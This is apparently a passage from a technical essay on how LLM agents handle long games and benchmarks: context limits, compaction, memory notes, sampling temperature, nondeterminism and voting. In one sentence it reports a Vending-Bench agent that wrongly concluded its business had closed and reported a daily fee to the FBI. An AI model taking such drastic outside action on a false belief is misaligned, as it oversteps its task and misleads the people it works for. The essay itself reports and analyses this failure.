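The benefit also depends on the model. On the 21 public games of DiG-bench, a set of text games with hidden rules, GPT-6 Astra with medium reasoning won 11 games in the basic harness and 19 with Schema. Schema also cut the number of lives it lost from 96 to 34. With maximum reasoning, it won 19 games without Schema and 21 with it. GPT-6.2 Astra later scored 100% on the semi-private ARC-AGI-3 games using only retained reasoning and compacted history, so a strong enough model can learn the rules of those games without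 a harness that makes it write and test a program.

These games also suit the method well because the same action in the same state always has the same result, so one failed prediction proves the program wrong. In a game with dice, a surprising result may just be chance. In a game against an opponent, even a program that predicts the board perfectly doesn't predict the opponent's choices, so it has to be combined with a search through possible replies. Lou and colleagues suggest making such a search possible with Code World Models, an earlier method in which a language model writes the full rules of a game as code. They consider this method hard to apply to text games, and when they had Gemini write complete playing programs, they tried only one-player games.

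## Limits on what the agent can keep in view

Schema can test a program against a whole game only because its harness stores every observation. Most agents have no such store and work from the text in their prompts. When one of them loses track of something, people often blame "context length", a phrase that covers three different limits.

### Three limits with one name

The context window sets a hard limit on how much text the agent can keep in view. *You don't need long context* (Belcak, Muralidharan and colleagues, 2026) lists current models with windows from 200,000 tokens for MiniMax M2.7 to 1.05 million for GPT-5.6 Sol, which is enough to hold the King James Old Testament.

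A model can also use a long prompt badly even when the prompt fits easily in its context window. It may overlook a fact it needs in the prompt, or find the fact and still reason less well than it would from a short prompt.

The harness may also leave out text that would have fit in the context window. *AgenticSTS* (Cheng, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent's memory as "a contract about what each future decision is allowed to see". A harness can restrict what the agent sees much more than the window requires. For example, the ARC-AGI-3 harness discarded GPT-5.6 Sol's reasoning after every action, even though the model had a window of more than a million tokens.

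A larger context window removes only the hard limit on prompt length. An agent that uses long prompts poorly may do even worse as the prompt grows, and the extra room doesn't help if the harness keeps discarding the same text.

### A token budget for a long game

Let $W$ be the size of the window, $F$ the fixed text such as the rules, $R$ the room the model needs for its reasoning and answer, and $\tau$ the number of tokens that each turn adds to the history. The whole history fits for

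$$n = \frac{W - F - R}{\tau}$$

turns. After that, the harness has to drop or shorten something.

In ARC-AGI-3, $\tau$ is large. Each 64-by-64 grid has 4,096 cells, and OpenAI reports that its tokenizer uses about one token for each character of a grid. If the move and a short note add another 100 tokens, each turn costs about 4,200. These are the results when $F$ and $R$ are small enough to ignore:

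| Room for history | Turns that fit |
|---|---|
| 175,000 tokens | 41 |
| 200,000 tokens | 47 |
| 1,000,000 tokens | 238 |

A list game that adds 30 tokens a turn would need more than 6,000 moves to fill the 200,000-token window.

The 175,000-token row is close to the limit in the official ARC-AGI-3 harness of July 2026, which dropped the oldest messages first. Those messages come from the tutorial level, where the agent learns what each key does. Claude Opus 4.7 took 37 actions to finish the first level of ka59. At that pace, an agent under the July limit would start to lose its earliest experiments a few moves into the second level. It would still have dozens of recent grids, most nearly identical, but not the one that showed what happened when it first pressed a key.

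Even the largest context windows are too small for some games. GPT-6 Astra had reached frame 708 of the game wa30 when it wrote a note that ARC Prize quotes, and the full grids for 708 frames take up 2.9 million tokens.

Keeping the model's reasoning fills the window sooner. If the model writes 2,000 tokens of reasoning per turn and the harness keeps them all, $\tau$ rises to 6,200 and 175,000 tokens last only 28 turns. A harness that retains reasoning therefore usually needs compaction too.

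Developers also have a financial reason to cut the history before the window is full. Belcak and colleagues measured the cost of running three large open models on rented hardware. Each generated token cost 3.6 to 7 times as much with a window of 256,000 tokens as with one of 16,000.

### Why accuracy falls before the window is full

Du, Tian and colleagues (2025), in *Context Length Alone Hurts LLM Performance Despite Perfect Retrieval*, changed only the amount of text around each problem. They split short problems in arithmetic, general knowledge and programming into the evidence and the question, then inserted up to 30,000 tokens of unrelated essays between the two. In a separate test, they asked the models to recite the evidence and the question, and counted any difference from the original as a failure.

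Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model, recited 970 of 1,000 general-knowledge problems perfectly in a 30,000-token context, but its accuracy in answering them fell by 24.2%. Retrieval failures therefore explain little of the drop.

The essays may also have lowered accuracy by distracting the models. When Du and colleagues replaced the essays with blank space, accuracy generally improved but remained well below its level on the short problems. Models tend to use information in the middle of a long text less reliably than information near either end (the "lost in the middle" effect), so they then moved the evidence to the end of the prompt, right next to the question. Llama's accuracy still fell by up to 20%.

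In the strictest version, Du and colleagues masked the filler so that the model could attend only to the words in the short problem. Only the distance between the evidence and the question differed. On a task that asked for the sum of three numbers from a list, Llama's accuracy fell from 97% with no filler to 47% with 30,000 masked tokens. Du and colleagues link this drop to earlier findings that training leaves models better at handling some positions and distances than others.

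Larger commercial models lost less accuracy. GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 scored 100% on the sums at every length, although GPT-4o lost 7 points on school mathematics problems at 30,000 tokens. The published figures for Claude are identical for two unrelated tasks, which looks like a copying error. All these models are now old, and 30,000 tokens is only about seven turns of ARC-AGI-3.

The model recovered much of the lost accuracy when it first copied out the relevant evidence and then solved the problem in a new, short prompt containing only that evidence. With 26,250 tokens of essays, this method raised the accuracy of Mistral 7B, another small open model, from 35.5% to 66.7% on the school mathematics problems.

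Agents face a harder version of this test, because the text between two related steps is a record of other things they have done. *Evaluating Long-Context Reasoning in LLM-Based WebAgents* (Chung, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) tested four models, including Claude 3.7 and o4-mini, on web tasks with irrelevant tasks inserted between the parts that depended on each other. With histories of 25,000 to 150,000 tokens, success rates fell from 40–50% to less than 10%. The inserted tasks added both length and distraction, so the experiment can't separate their effects.

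Games make distraction worse because an old grid looks just like a current one. They also scatter the facts the agent needs. After ten removals in the list game, the agent has to start from the original list and apply all ten in order, and missing even one gives it the wrong list.

In *When Does Memory Help?*, Mishra (2026) tested how well tool-using agents handle facts that change. Agents whose memory retrieved old messages similar to the current request succeeded on updated facts 30% to 95% of the time, depending on the model, compared with 70% to 100% for agents whose memory updated a fact when new information arrived. Even when agents retrieved the correct value, they acted on it only 55% of the time.

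One response is to put the current state next to where the model is writing. *When Instructions Change* (2026) trains a model to begin each turn by listing the instructions that still apply and marking those that have lapsed. The written belief states in the bomb game work on the same principle.

### OpenAI's test of the ARC-AGI-3 harness

GPT-5.6 Sol had finished Pokémon FireRed, so OpenAI was puzzled when it scored only 7.8% on ARC-AGI-3. In July 2026, OpenAI tried a version of the harness that kept the model's private reasoning from one action to the next and compacted the history at 175,000 tokens, instead of dropping the oldest messages at 175,000 characters. The two limits allow almost the same amount of history because grids make up nearly all the text.

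On the public games, GPT-5.6 Sol's score rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, with about a sixth as many output tokens. It finished all six levels of one game in which no frontier model on the leaderboard had got past the first. OpenAI estimates from gameplay logs that the average human tester still scored higher, at 48%.

The saving in tokens suggests that the model had done worse because it couldn't read its earlier plans and conclusions. Once it could, it thought less per move and followed more consistent strategies. OpenAI also notes that if a harness only drops old messages, the context stays nearly full for most of a long game, which can slightly impair the model.

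OpenAI published a score only for both changes together, so we can't tell how much each contributed. OpenAI trains its models with retained reasoning and summarized histories, so some of the gain may come from testing the model under conditions similar to its training. The 38.3% also can't be compared directly with scores on the semi-private games, and it isn't clear which set is harder. ARC Prize's testing policy describes the public games as harder, but GPT-5.6 Sol scored higher on them than on the semi-private games with the official harness.

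### ARC Prize's comparison for GPT-6 Astra

In September, ARC Prize ran its own comparison on the semi-private games, with GPT-6 Astra at six levels of reasoning effort. The scores and total costs, to the nearest thousand dollars, were:

| Reasoning effort | Score, Standard harness (self-chosen notes) | Score, Provider Adapter (retained reasoning and compaction) | Cost, Standard | Cost, Provider Adapter |
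|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% | $26,000 | $17,000 |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% | $37,000 | $18,000 |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% | $41,000 | $19,000 |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% | $48,000 | $19,000 |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% | $38,000 | $21,000 |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% | $50,000 | $23,000 |

The two best scores, 62.7% and 99.9%, come from different effort levels. When the effort level is the same, the gap between scores ranges from 36 points at maximum effort to 80 points at low effort.

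Reasoning effort made a large difference with the Standard harness and very little with the Provider Adapter. This may be because an agent without its earlier reasoning has to reconstruct its understanding on every turn, and can reconstruct more if it thinks for longer. An agent that keeps its conclusions doesn't need to do this. Oddly, the model did twice as well with no reasoning effort as with low effort in the Standard harness. ARC Prize uses a single run for each score, so some of this may be chance, and the small differences within the Provider Adapter column are probably meaningless.

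The bottom row also shows that retained reasoning can't explain the whole gain. With effort set to "none", the model should have little or no private reasoning to retain, yet the Provider Adapter raised its score by 61 points. Most of the gain at that setting must have come from other differences between the harnesses. The Standard harness gives every company's models the same minimal interface, and the model decides what to carry forward in visible notes. The Provider Adapter uses the company's own conversation management, including its compaction. By default, ARC Prize gives the model no code execution or other tools in either harness.

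The Provider Adapter was also more efficient. ARC Prize compared the 167 combinations of game and effort level that the model solved in both harnesses, across public and semi-private games. The Provider Adapter runs took less than a third of the time and used 49% fewer tokens in total.

### Vending-Bench: did a full memory cause the failures?

An agent may fail when its memory is full, but for some other reason. *Vending-Bench* (Backlund and Petersson, 2025) looked for a connection between full memory and failure in a simulated vending-machine business. The agent starts with $500 and pays a fee of $2 a day. It emails suppliers, sets prices and has a second agent restock the machine. A run lasts up to 2,000 messages and uses about 25 million tokens, but the model receives only the most recent 30,000 tokens of history. The agent can also save information in a scratchpad and two databases.

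Every model had runs that went badly wrong. Claude 3.5 Sonnet finished with $2,218 on average, more than the $844 of the one human player, but in one run it sold nothing. Backlund and Petersson recorded when each model's 30,000 tokens filled up and when it stopped making sales, averaged over its runs:

| Model | Day memory filled | Day sales stopped |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 51 | 102 |
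| o3-mini | 52 | 86 |
| GPT-4o mini | 57 | 71 |
| GPT-4o | 50 | 65 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 47 | 50 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 33 | 35 |
| Gemini 2.0 Pro | 111 | 25 |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 9 | 15 |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 32 | 8 |

The growing prompt does not seem to have caused the failures, because Claude 3.5 Sonnet kept selling for 51 days after its prompt had reached its maximum length. The prompt was also far shorter than the models' context windows, which held between 100,000 and 2 million tokens.

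Backlund and Petersson also report a correlation of only 0.167 between the two columns, but without Gemini 2.0 Pro, the correlation among the other eight models is 0.81. Gemini 2.0 Pro's average and worst scores are identical, which suggests that its row may come from a single run. Even the higher correlation wouldn't prove that a full memory causes failure, because a model that writes more per day both fills its memory and reaches the message limit in fewer days.

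Once the memory is full, the harness drops old text on every turn. Seven of the nine models stopped selling after this began, so lost information could have contributed to their failures. Backlund and Petersson suggest that the breakdowns "do not stem from memory limits", but their timing data are evidence only against a growing prompt as the cause, not against the loss of old text.

The transcripts give clearer evidence of a false belief. When a supplier emailed an expected delivery date, the agent would assume on the morning of that date that the goods had arrived, a mistake it can make even with the email still in its context. The goods often came later in the day, so the attempt to restock failed, and the agent turned to irrelevant actions when it could have just waited. One Claude 3.5 Sonnet agent decided that the business had closed and reported the daily fee to the FBI as a crime.

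In another experiment, Backlund and Petersson gave GPT-4o mini 10,000, 30,000 or 60,000 tokens of history. The agents with more history did worse. Each setting had only five runs and the results varied a lot, but they don't suggest that this model needed a longer history.

### YC-Bench and the value of notes

In *YC-Bench* (He, Jain and colleagues, 2026), models run a simulated startup for a year with $200,000 of starting capital. The agent accepts contracts, assigns employees and pays monthly salaries. About a third of the clients are adversarial. After the agent accepts one of their contracts, the game secretly increases the work so much that the deadline is almost impossible to meet.

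The harness keeps only the last 20 turns of conversation. The agent also has a scratchpad, which the harness inserts into every prompt, so its contents remain available until the agent overwrites them. He et al. tested 12 models three times each. Claude Opus 4.6, GLM-5 and GPT-5.4 finished with more than $1 million on average, while seven models finished with less than they started with.

He and colleagues call scratchpad use the strongest predictor of success:

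| Model, in order of final funds | Scratchpad entries per 100 turns |
|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 5.6 |
| GLM-5 | 2.7 |
| GPT-5.4 | 10.6 |
| Kimi-K2.5 | 0.6 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 0.2 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite | 0.9 |
| GPT-5.4 Mini | 0.2 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 4.6 |
| Qwen 3.5-397B | 0.7 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.0 |
| GPT-5.4 Nano | 0.0 |
| Grok 4.20 Beta | 0.4 |

The rank correlation between note-taking and success is about 0.66, which is strong, but there are clear exceptions. The correlation doesn't show that the notes caused the success. A stronger model may write more notes and make better decisions for other reasons, and He and colleagues did not run the strong models without a scratchpad. The agent could also use a command to look up each client's past successes and failures, so it could recover the most important fact without notes.

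The best agents used their notes in a way that plausibly helped. Opus 4.6 rewrote its scratchpad about 34 times per run and had usually identified the adversarial clients by turn 25, soon after the first turns started dropping out of view. It then avoided those clients, although in one run it accepted a contract from a client on its blacklist.

An agent that writes many notes still has to follow them and keep them up to date. On turn 7 of one run, Claude Sonnet 4.6 correctly noted how to check whether a contract was feasible and that it should take one task at a time. On turn 8, it accepted four contracts without inspecting them. It also stopped updating its notes, which recorded a balance of $152,000 when the company was $3,000 in debt. Grok 4.20 wrote accurate warnings that it was running out of money but kept taking bad contracts. Better memory wouldn't have fixed either failure, because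 both models ignored correct notes they had already written.

He and colleagues also tested four models with between 20 and 50 turns in view. GPT-5.4 did best with 20. The other three did best with 30 and got worse beyond that. GPT-5.4 Mini's final funds were 123% higher with 30 turns than with 20.

### When a longer history does harm

*No Reset* (2026) finds a similar tradeoff in newer models working through a series of software tasks. With a million-token window, the models could keep up to 900,000 tokens of raw history, but every model's score fell, by 4.3 points for GPT-5.4, 7.1 for Claude Opus 4.6 and 15.1 for DeepSeek v4 Pro. On another benchmark, shrinking the window to 32,000 tokens forced frequent summaries and lowered accuracy by 2 to 12 points.

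The content of the history can matter more than its length. In *The Memory Curse in LLM Agents*, seven models played 500 rounds of four social dilemma games, in which each player is tempted to act selfishly but everyone does better if all cooperate. Showing the models more of the past reduced cooperation in 18 of the 28 combinations of model and game. Replacing the real record with an invented one in which the players had cooperated, without changing the prompt's length, restored cooperation. The decline was therefore caused by what the history contained, much as in self-conditioning. With long histories, the models' reasoning also focused more on past rounds and less on future payoffs.

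### What each remedy can lose or distort

| Remedy | What it keeps | What can go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Notes | What the agent chose to write down | The agent leaves out a fact, lets a note go stale or ignores it |
| Compaction | A summary of the history | The summary omits a detail or turns a guess into a fact |
| Searchable files | Every observation | The agent doesn't know what to search for |
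| Retained reasoning | The plans and explanations behind earlier moves | Old mistakes stay in view and the window fills sooner |

Notes help only if the agent reads them. In Vending-Bench, Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote a long summary in its scratchpad every day and never opened it again. YC-Bench avoids this problem by putting the scratchpad in every prompt, but Sonnet 4.6 still ignored its own rules.

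Compaction can be written as a rule. *Towards Reliable Context Compression for Long-Horizon Agents* (2026) uses $\bar z_{t+1}$ for the current text plus the latest action and observation, $B$ for the token budget and $\mathcal{C}$ for the program that shortens the text:

$$z_{t+1} = \begin{cases} \bar z_{t+1} & \text{if } |\bar z_{t+1}| \le B \\ \mathcal{C}(\bar z_{t+1}; B) & \text{if } |\bar z_{t+1}| > B \end{cases}$$

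After a compaction, the summary is the agent's only record of the past, and the next compaction starts from it. If a summary omits a fact, later summaries can't restore it.

Suppose an agent playing LS20, the game with single-use refueling stations, uses the station in the left corridor early on. Later, the harness compacts the history to: "Each move costs energy. Stations restore energy. Next, collect the key at the top right." Every sentence is true, but the summary omits the facts that stations work only once and that the left one is spent. The agent plans a route past that station and runs out of energy.

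In a long game, even reliable compaction can lose facts because it happens many times. With a budget of 175,000 tokens, 4,200 tokens per turn and summaries of 5,000 tokens, the harness compacts about every 40 turns, or 17 times in 700 turns. If each compaction has a 99% chance of keeping a particular fact, the fact has an 84% chance of surviving all 17. In practice, a good summary is more likely to keep facts that look important, so the facts at greatest risk are those that become important only later, such as which station the agent has already used.

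The timing of compaction also matters. *Self-Compacting Language Model Agents* (2026) describes how compaction at fixed intervals can interrupt an agent in the middle of a subgoal and erase details it still needs. Waiting until the window is nearly full avoids some of these interruptions, but it leaves the model working with stale and mistaken text for longer.

In *Letting Models Manage Their Own Context*, Cabral (2026) let models decide what to compact and when. With a budget of 32,000 tokens, this raised GPT 6.1's score on a document research test from 21% to 56%. Models differed widely in how often they used this option.

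Compaction can also fail for technical reasons. *T1* (2026) describes a training run in which the requested summary length didn't match the available budget, so 98.3% of attempts to write a full summary failed. The harness used a short fragment of the history instead. Agents repeated work, and the average run grew from 22 turns to 30. Someone who saw only the longer runs might have thought the agents were planning badly.

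Belcak and colleagues are more optimistic about compaction, finding that frontier models lose little or no accuracy on a broad range of tasks when frequent compaction keeps their contexts short. In their software tasks, the agent can reopen files, so much of what a summary omits is still available. In a game, the agent usually can't look at an earlier position again, so an omission does more harm.

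A harness can recreate that advantage by saving the history itself. In *Forget Freely, Grep Later*, Yang, Shi and Zhao (2026) combine summaries with a complete text log that the agent can search for particular words or patterns. They trained the small open model Qwen3.5-9B to use this system and several alternatives. On the ContextBench test, it scored 95–97% with the searchable log and at most 21% with methods that permanently discarded information. In *Self-Context*, Su (2026) uses a related approach in which the agent replaces part of its history with a summary and restores the original when needed.

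A complete log helps only if the agent realizes that something is missing from its summary. In the LS20 example, the agent could search the log for "left station" and find that it had already refueled there. But the summary gives it no reason to doubt the station, so it may never search.

An agent that retains its reasoning doesn't have to guess in advance what it will need, at least until the next compaction. Retained reasoning may be harder to inspect, since ARC Prize can't read the reasoning that the Provider Adapter preserves for GPT-6 Astra. It can also preserve a false theory of the game along with the arguments that made the theory convincing.

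Removing earlier reasoning may have helped in the running-sum experiments, where the agent needs only the latest total. In ARC-AGI-3, however, the reasoning from turn 10 may contain the only explanation of what a key does.

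## Randomness in sampling

An agent can see the whole history, read it correctly and still lose because it happens to sample a wrong token, as when it produced pop(2) instead of pop(1) in the list game. Lowering the temperature makes these errors rarer if the model gives the right move the highest probability.

### What temperature does to a move

Before each token, the model computes a score $z_i$, called a logit, for every token in its vocabulary. The softmax formula turns these scores into probabilities, with $T$ as the temperature:

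$$p_i = \frac{e^{z_i/T}}{\sum_j e^{z_j/T}}$$

If there are only two possible moves and each is a single token, the ratio of their probabilities is

$$\frac{p_1}{p_2} = e^{(z_1 - z_2)/T}$$

Halving the temperature squares the ratio between the probabilities of two moves. If an agent has one right move and one wrong move, and picks the right one with a probability of 0.95 at temperature 1, the right move is 19 times as likely as the wrong one. At temperature 0.5 it is 361 times as likely, so its probability rises to about 0.997. If a game needs fifty such moves in a row, the agent's chance of success rises from 8% to 87%.

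At temperature zero the formula would divide by zero, so the software just picks the token with the highest score. This is greedy decoding.

| Temperature | Right move, 95% at temperature 1 | Fifty of these in a row | Right move, 40% at temperature 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 81.3% | 0.003% | 44.9% |
| 1 | 95% | 7.7% | 40% |
| 0.5 | 99.7% | 87% | 30.8% |
| 0.25 | 99.999% | 99.96% | 16.5% |
| 0 | 100% | 100% | 0% |

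When the right move starts at 40%, a lower temperature makes the error more certain, and greedy decoding makes it every time.

This arithmetic is exact only when a single token decides the move. An agent that reasons first generates hundreds or thousands of tokens, and picking the most likely token each time (greedy decoding) doesn't always lead to the most likely move. Suppose 40% of the model's lines of reasoning open with one phrase and end in pop(2), while two other openings, at 30% each, both end in pop(1). The agent then plays pop(1) 60% of the time when sampling at temperature 1, but always plays pop(2) under greedy decoding.

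### Random and systematic errors

Suppose an agent must choose the right move in each of ten positions to win a game. Agent A has a 90% chance of being right in each position, while Agent B is always right in nine positions and always wrong in the tenth. Both have an average step accuracy of 90%, but A wins 35% of its games and B wins none.

A's errors are random, while B's error is systematic. An experimenter can tell them apart by replaying the same position many times. A makes the wrong move in about a tenth of the replays, while B repeats its mistake every time. A lower temperature would help A a great deal but would not help B, which needs better information or better reasoning in the tenth position.

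Most real errors fall somewhere in between, since a model may choose wrongly in 70% of replays of one position and 2% of another. The important distinction is whether the right move is the most likely one. If it is, errors are deviations from the agent's usual answer, but otherwise the usual answer is itself wrong.

### Why temperature zero doesn't give identical games

The same prompt often produces different text even under greedy decoding, which involves no random draws. *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (Thinking Machines Lab, September 2025) reports that Qwen3-235B gave 80 different answers when sent the same request 1,000 times at temperature zero. All 1,000 responses were identical for the first 102 tokens, which included the physicist Richard Feynman's birth date, May 11, 1918. Then 992 continued with "Queens, New York" and 8 with "New York City".

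Computers store most numbers with limited precision, so rounding can make a sum depend on the order of the additions. For example, adding 0.1 to $10^{20}$ and then subtracting $10^{20}$ gives 0, because rounding removes the 0.1. Subtracting $10^{20}$ from itself first and then adding 0.1 gives 0.1.

A server usually handles requests from many users in a batch, and the size of the batch affects the order in which the hardware adds numbers. The scores for an agent's next token can therefore change slightly with how busy the server is. When Thinking Machines Lab replaced the relevant operations with versions that add in the same order regardless of batch size, all 1,000 answers were identical. *The Token Not Taken* (2026) points out that a random seed, the number that starts the sampler's sequence of draws, controls the sampling but not these numerical differences.

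Consistent arithmetic is slower. In a test with a smaller model, it raised the time to answer 1,000 requests from 26 seconds to 42. *LLM-42* (2026) reports that a single request needing it could cut a server's throughput by 56%, because every other request in the batch also slowed down. The paper suggests this is why providers rarely use the method outside debugging and verification.

Rounding changes the output only when two tokens are nearly tied. Yuan, Li and colleagues (2025) give an example in *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?*. In one run, the model gave "know" a probability of 49.75% and "have" 43.91%. In another run with the same preceding text, "have" led by 46.65% to 46.64%. The researchers also tested a small reasoning model on a mathematics competition with 12 combinations of graphics card, number of cards and batch size. With greedy decoding, the standard deviation of its accuracy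 across these combinations was 9 percentage points in a common 16-bit number format and zero in a 32-bit format.

Reusing calculations adds another source of variation. Agents resend their growing history on every turn, and servers often save time by reusing calculations from text they have already processed. *Same Request, Different Answer* (2026) compared this with recalculating everything, using greedy decoding and one request at a time so that batching couldn't affect the results. For the small model Qwen2.5-7B, the two methods produced different text in 37% of multi-turn episodes, or 82% when the model's weights were compressed to a four-bit format. With reuse switched off, repeated runs matched exactly. On separate mathematics problems, the choice of method turned some right answers wrong and some wrong answers right, with no detectable change in average accuracy. These numerical differences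 help explain why two runs of an agent differ, but they are unlikely to explain why its average falls below an oracle's.

A single changed token can greatly affect a run, since the model reads it before writing everything that follows. *On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus, 2026) traces two attempts by Qwen3-32B to add a feature to Django, a web framework. At temperature zero, both attempts began with the same 93 tokens of reasoning. One then continued with "Let me search", looked in one file, put its change in the wrong place and failed. The other continued with "Let me check", looked through a whole directory and succeeded.

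Long games give two supposedly identical runs many chances to diverge. If one token in 10,000 has two top candidates so close in probability that the choice can flip between runs, a game in which the model writes 100,000 tokens contains about ten such tokens, and the runs will almost certainly diverge. In Connect Four, one piece in a different column changes the position both players face for the rest of the game.

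### Games that call for randomness

In rock-paper-scissors, a player who always chooses rock loses every round to an opponent who notices, while one who chooses each option with probability $\tfrac13$ breaks even on average against anyone. A rule that assigns a probability to each move is called a mixed strategy. When no player can do better by changing only their own strategy, the players' strategies form a Nash equilibrium.

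An optimal player doesn't need to randomize in tic-tac-toe, Nim or Connect Four, where players take turns and see everything. Even an opponent who knows the player's strategy can't push the result below the minimax value. Randomizing becomes useful when players move simultaneously or hide information, as in poker.

In *Do Language Models Mix?*, Foster (2026) tested six models on asymmetric matching pennies, a game with simultaneous moves. Each cell below gives Row's prize, then Column's, and $k$ is 2, 4 or 8.

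| | Column plays Left | Column plays Right |
|---|---|---|
| Row plays Top | $k$, 1 | 1, 2 |
| Row plays Bottom | 1, 2 | 2, 1 |

If Row plays Top with probability $p$, Column expects $p + 2(1-p)$ from Left and $2p + (1-p)$ from Right. These are equal only when $p = \tfrac12$. At any other value, Column does better by always choosing one side. Row should therefore play Top half the time, however large $k$ gets. The same calculation for Row's payoffs shows that Column should play Left with probability $1/k$.

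All six models instead responded to the size of their own prize. With reasoning switched on and $k = 8$, they played Top in 95% to 99.7% of replies, close to the 96% in an earlier experiment with people. In a sample of replies from three of the models, Foster found that they often calculated the right probabilities and then argued for a single move, so lack of knowledge wasn't the main problem. One model wrote that it would be flipping a coin in equilibrium, then added "But since I have to pick one" and played Top.

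An LLM agent can't choose its moves at random, even though it draws every token at random. Once its reasoning has concluded that it should choose Right because Right has the larger weight, the token that names the move is almost certain.

In *Failure to Mix*, Yang and Zhang (2025) asked models to answer "1" with a stated probability, leaving them no strategy to work out. When asked to answer "1" 49% of the time, the models answered "0" nearly every time. Raising Gemini 2.5 Pro's temperature to 2, the maximum, had almost no effect. The softmax formula can explain this. If "0" has a probability of 99.99% at temperature 1 and "1" is the only alternative, "0" still has a probability of 99% at temperature 2.

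Foster found the same pattern in newer models. Whenever the two stated probabilities differed, Claude Haiku 5.5 and Gemini 3.8 Flash gave the likelier answer. GPT-6 Luna gave the less likely answer in 6 of 960 replies; accurate sampling would have produced it in about 166. When shown their earlier choices, the models balanced the totals, but not randomly. Asked for an even split over ten choices, Gemma 4 produced exactly five of each in all 48 sequences, while a fair coin would do that in about 12. Models that balance their choices this way tend to alternate, which an opponent can learn to predict.

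When the probabilities were given, access to a random number generator mostly fixed the problem, reducing the models' average error from 15–19 percentage points to 1–3. In matching pennies, however, some models often didn't use the generator. Gemma 4 drew a number in only 7% of its decisions when $k$ was 4 or 8. Foster estimated that an opponent who had studied a model's choices could still earn 4% to 14% more than the equilibrium payoff against four of the six models.

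These tests involve only two answers. *UnpredictaBench* (Abaskohi, Dabiriaghdam and colleagues, 2026) set 448 problems with a wider range of outcomes, such as shuffling a list or predicting the output of a program that uses random numbers. It compared 100 independent answers to each problem with 10,000 draws from the true distribution. A model passed a problem unless a statistical test found very strong evidence that the two sets came from different distributions. Every model passed fewer than 40% of the problems. GPT-5.4 passed 15%, while Qwen-3.5-2B, which has only 2 billion parameters, passed 18%. The models did not use reasoning in the main tests, and allowing it helped only somewhat.

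Poor mixing can also hurt cooperation between agents. For example, two copies of a model may need to choose different tasks without communicating. According to *Strategic Algorithmic Monoculture* (2026), a higher temperature helped models make different choices but hurt them when they had to make the same choice. Even at the highest temperature, models were worse than people at making different choices.

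Exploration is another reason to randomize. Suppose lever A paid 1 on its first pull and lever B paid 0, although B pays more on average. A player who always pulls the lever with the better record may never return to B. Pulling a random lever 10% of the time would eventually reveal the mistake. (The next section covers agents that fail to explore even when they understand the game.)

A high temperature is a crude way to get this variety because it affects every token, including those that make a move readable. *Enhancing Language Agent Strategic Reasoning through Self-Play in Adversarial Games* (2025) tried temperatures from 0.2 to 1.2. The variety of moves peaked between 0.7 and 1.0, but the share of games in which the program could read the agent's moves peaked between 0.5 and 0.7. The best compromise for training was 0.7.

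### What repeated games can show

When an agent's results vary from run to run, one game is weak evidence of its skill. If the agent wins each game independently with probability $p$, its win rate over $n$ games has a standard error of $\sqrt{p(1-p)/n}$. For $p = 0.6$, the 95% confidence interval is about ±19 percentage points after 25 games, ±10 after 100 and ±3 after 1,000.

Bjarnason and colleagues measured this variation with 12 setups of coding agents, each of which attempted the same 500 tasks ten times. The best and worst runs of the same setup differed by 2.2 to 6.0 points. Temperature zero did not reliably reduce the spread. To have an 80% chance of detecting a true difference of $\delta$ between two agents at the usual 5% significance level, an experimenter needs roughly

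$$n = 15.7\left(\frac{\sigma}{\delta}\right)^2$$

runs of each, where $\sigma$ is the standard deviation between runs. The median in these experiments was 1.5 points, so detecting a difference of 2 points takes 9 runs and a difference of 1 point takes 36. Repeating the same tasks shows how much chance affects the score on those tasks. To find out how the agent does on other tasks, the experimenter needs more tasks.

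Repeated runs also let researchers ask whether an agent can ever win a game and whether it wins reliably. With $k$ independent tries at a game,

$$P(\text{at least one success}) = 1 - (1-p)^k, \qquad P(\text{all succeed}) = p^k$$

Papers often call the probability of success in at least one of $k$ tries pass@k, and the probability of success in all $k$ tries pass^k. If each try succeeds independently with probability $p = 0.6$, then for $k = 4$ they are about 97% and 13%. Pass@k is a sensible measure if the agent can retry a puzzle and check its answer, but pass^k matters more if each failure does serious harm.

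Averaged over many games, the two measures also help separate random errors from systematic ones. If an agent always wins 60% of the games and always loses the rest, both measures equal 60% for any $k$. They differ only when the agent wins some attempts at a game and loses others.

In one of Bjarnason and colleagues' setups, the coding model Devstral-2 solved 63.5% of tasks on an average try. It solved 76.2% at least once in five tries and 49.1% all five times. If every task had been equally hard and errors had been independent, it would have solved 99.4% at least once and 10.3% all five times. The averages also imply that after one failure on a task, the next four tries all failed 65% of the time, compared with less than 2% under the same assumptions. Most of this agent's failures were therefore on tasks it failed repeatedly, though chance decided many of its other failures.

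Reporting only the best of several runs inflates a score. Suppose an agent wins 60% of games on average and plays a set of 25 games five times. Its best run will win about 71% of games on average. If the experimenter keeps the best of the five results for each game, the expected score is 99%. Selective reruns also inflated Zeng and colleagues' first ARC-AGI-3 score, but less severely.

### Voting, and a million moves without an error

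Voting uses repeated tries within a game. The harness asks the model for the same move several times and plays the most common answer. If each answer is right with probability $p$ and the errors are independent, a majority of three is right with probability

$$p^3 + 3p^2(1-p)$$

If each sampled answer is independently right with probability $p = 0.9$, a majority vote of three is right 97.2% of the time, and a majority vote of five is right 99.1% of the time. Over fifty moves that must all be right, the success rate rises from 0.5% with single answers to 24% with three votes per move and 65% with five.

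Like a lower temperature, voting strengthens whatever the model already tends to do. If $p = 0.4$, a majority of three is right 35% of the time, and a majority of five is right 32% of the time. But voting counts moves rather than tokens, so it can find the most common move even when different lines of reasoning lead to it. In the earlier example with three openings, a vote would usually choose pop(1), while greedy decoding never does.

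Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues (2025), in *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors*, combined voting with very small steps in a system called MAKER. They used it on the Tower of Hanoi with 20 disks, which takes at least 1,048,575 moves. Reasoning models that wrote out the whole solution had begun to fail at around eight disks. MAKER handles each move as a separate problem:

1. The harness gives the model the method for solving the puzzle, the current position and the previous move. The model returns one move and the resulting position.
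2. The harness discards an answer if it is too long or has the wrong format, because such answers are more likely to be wrong.
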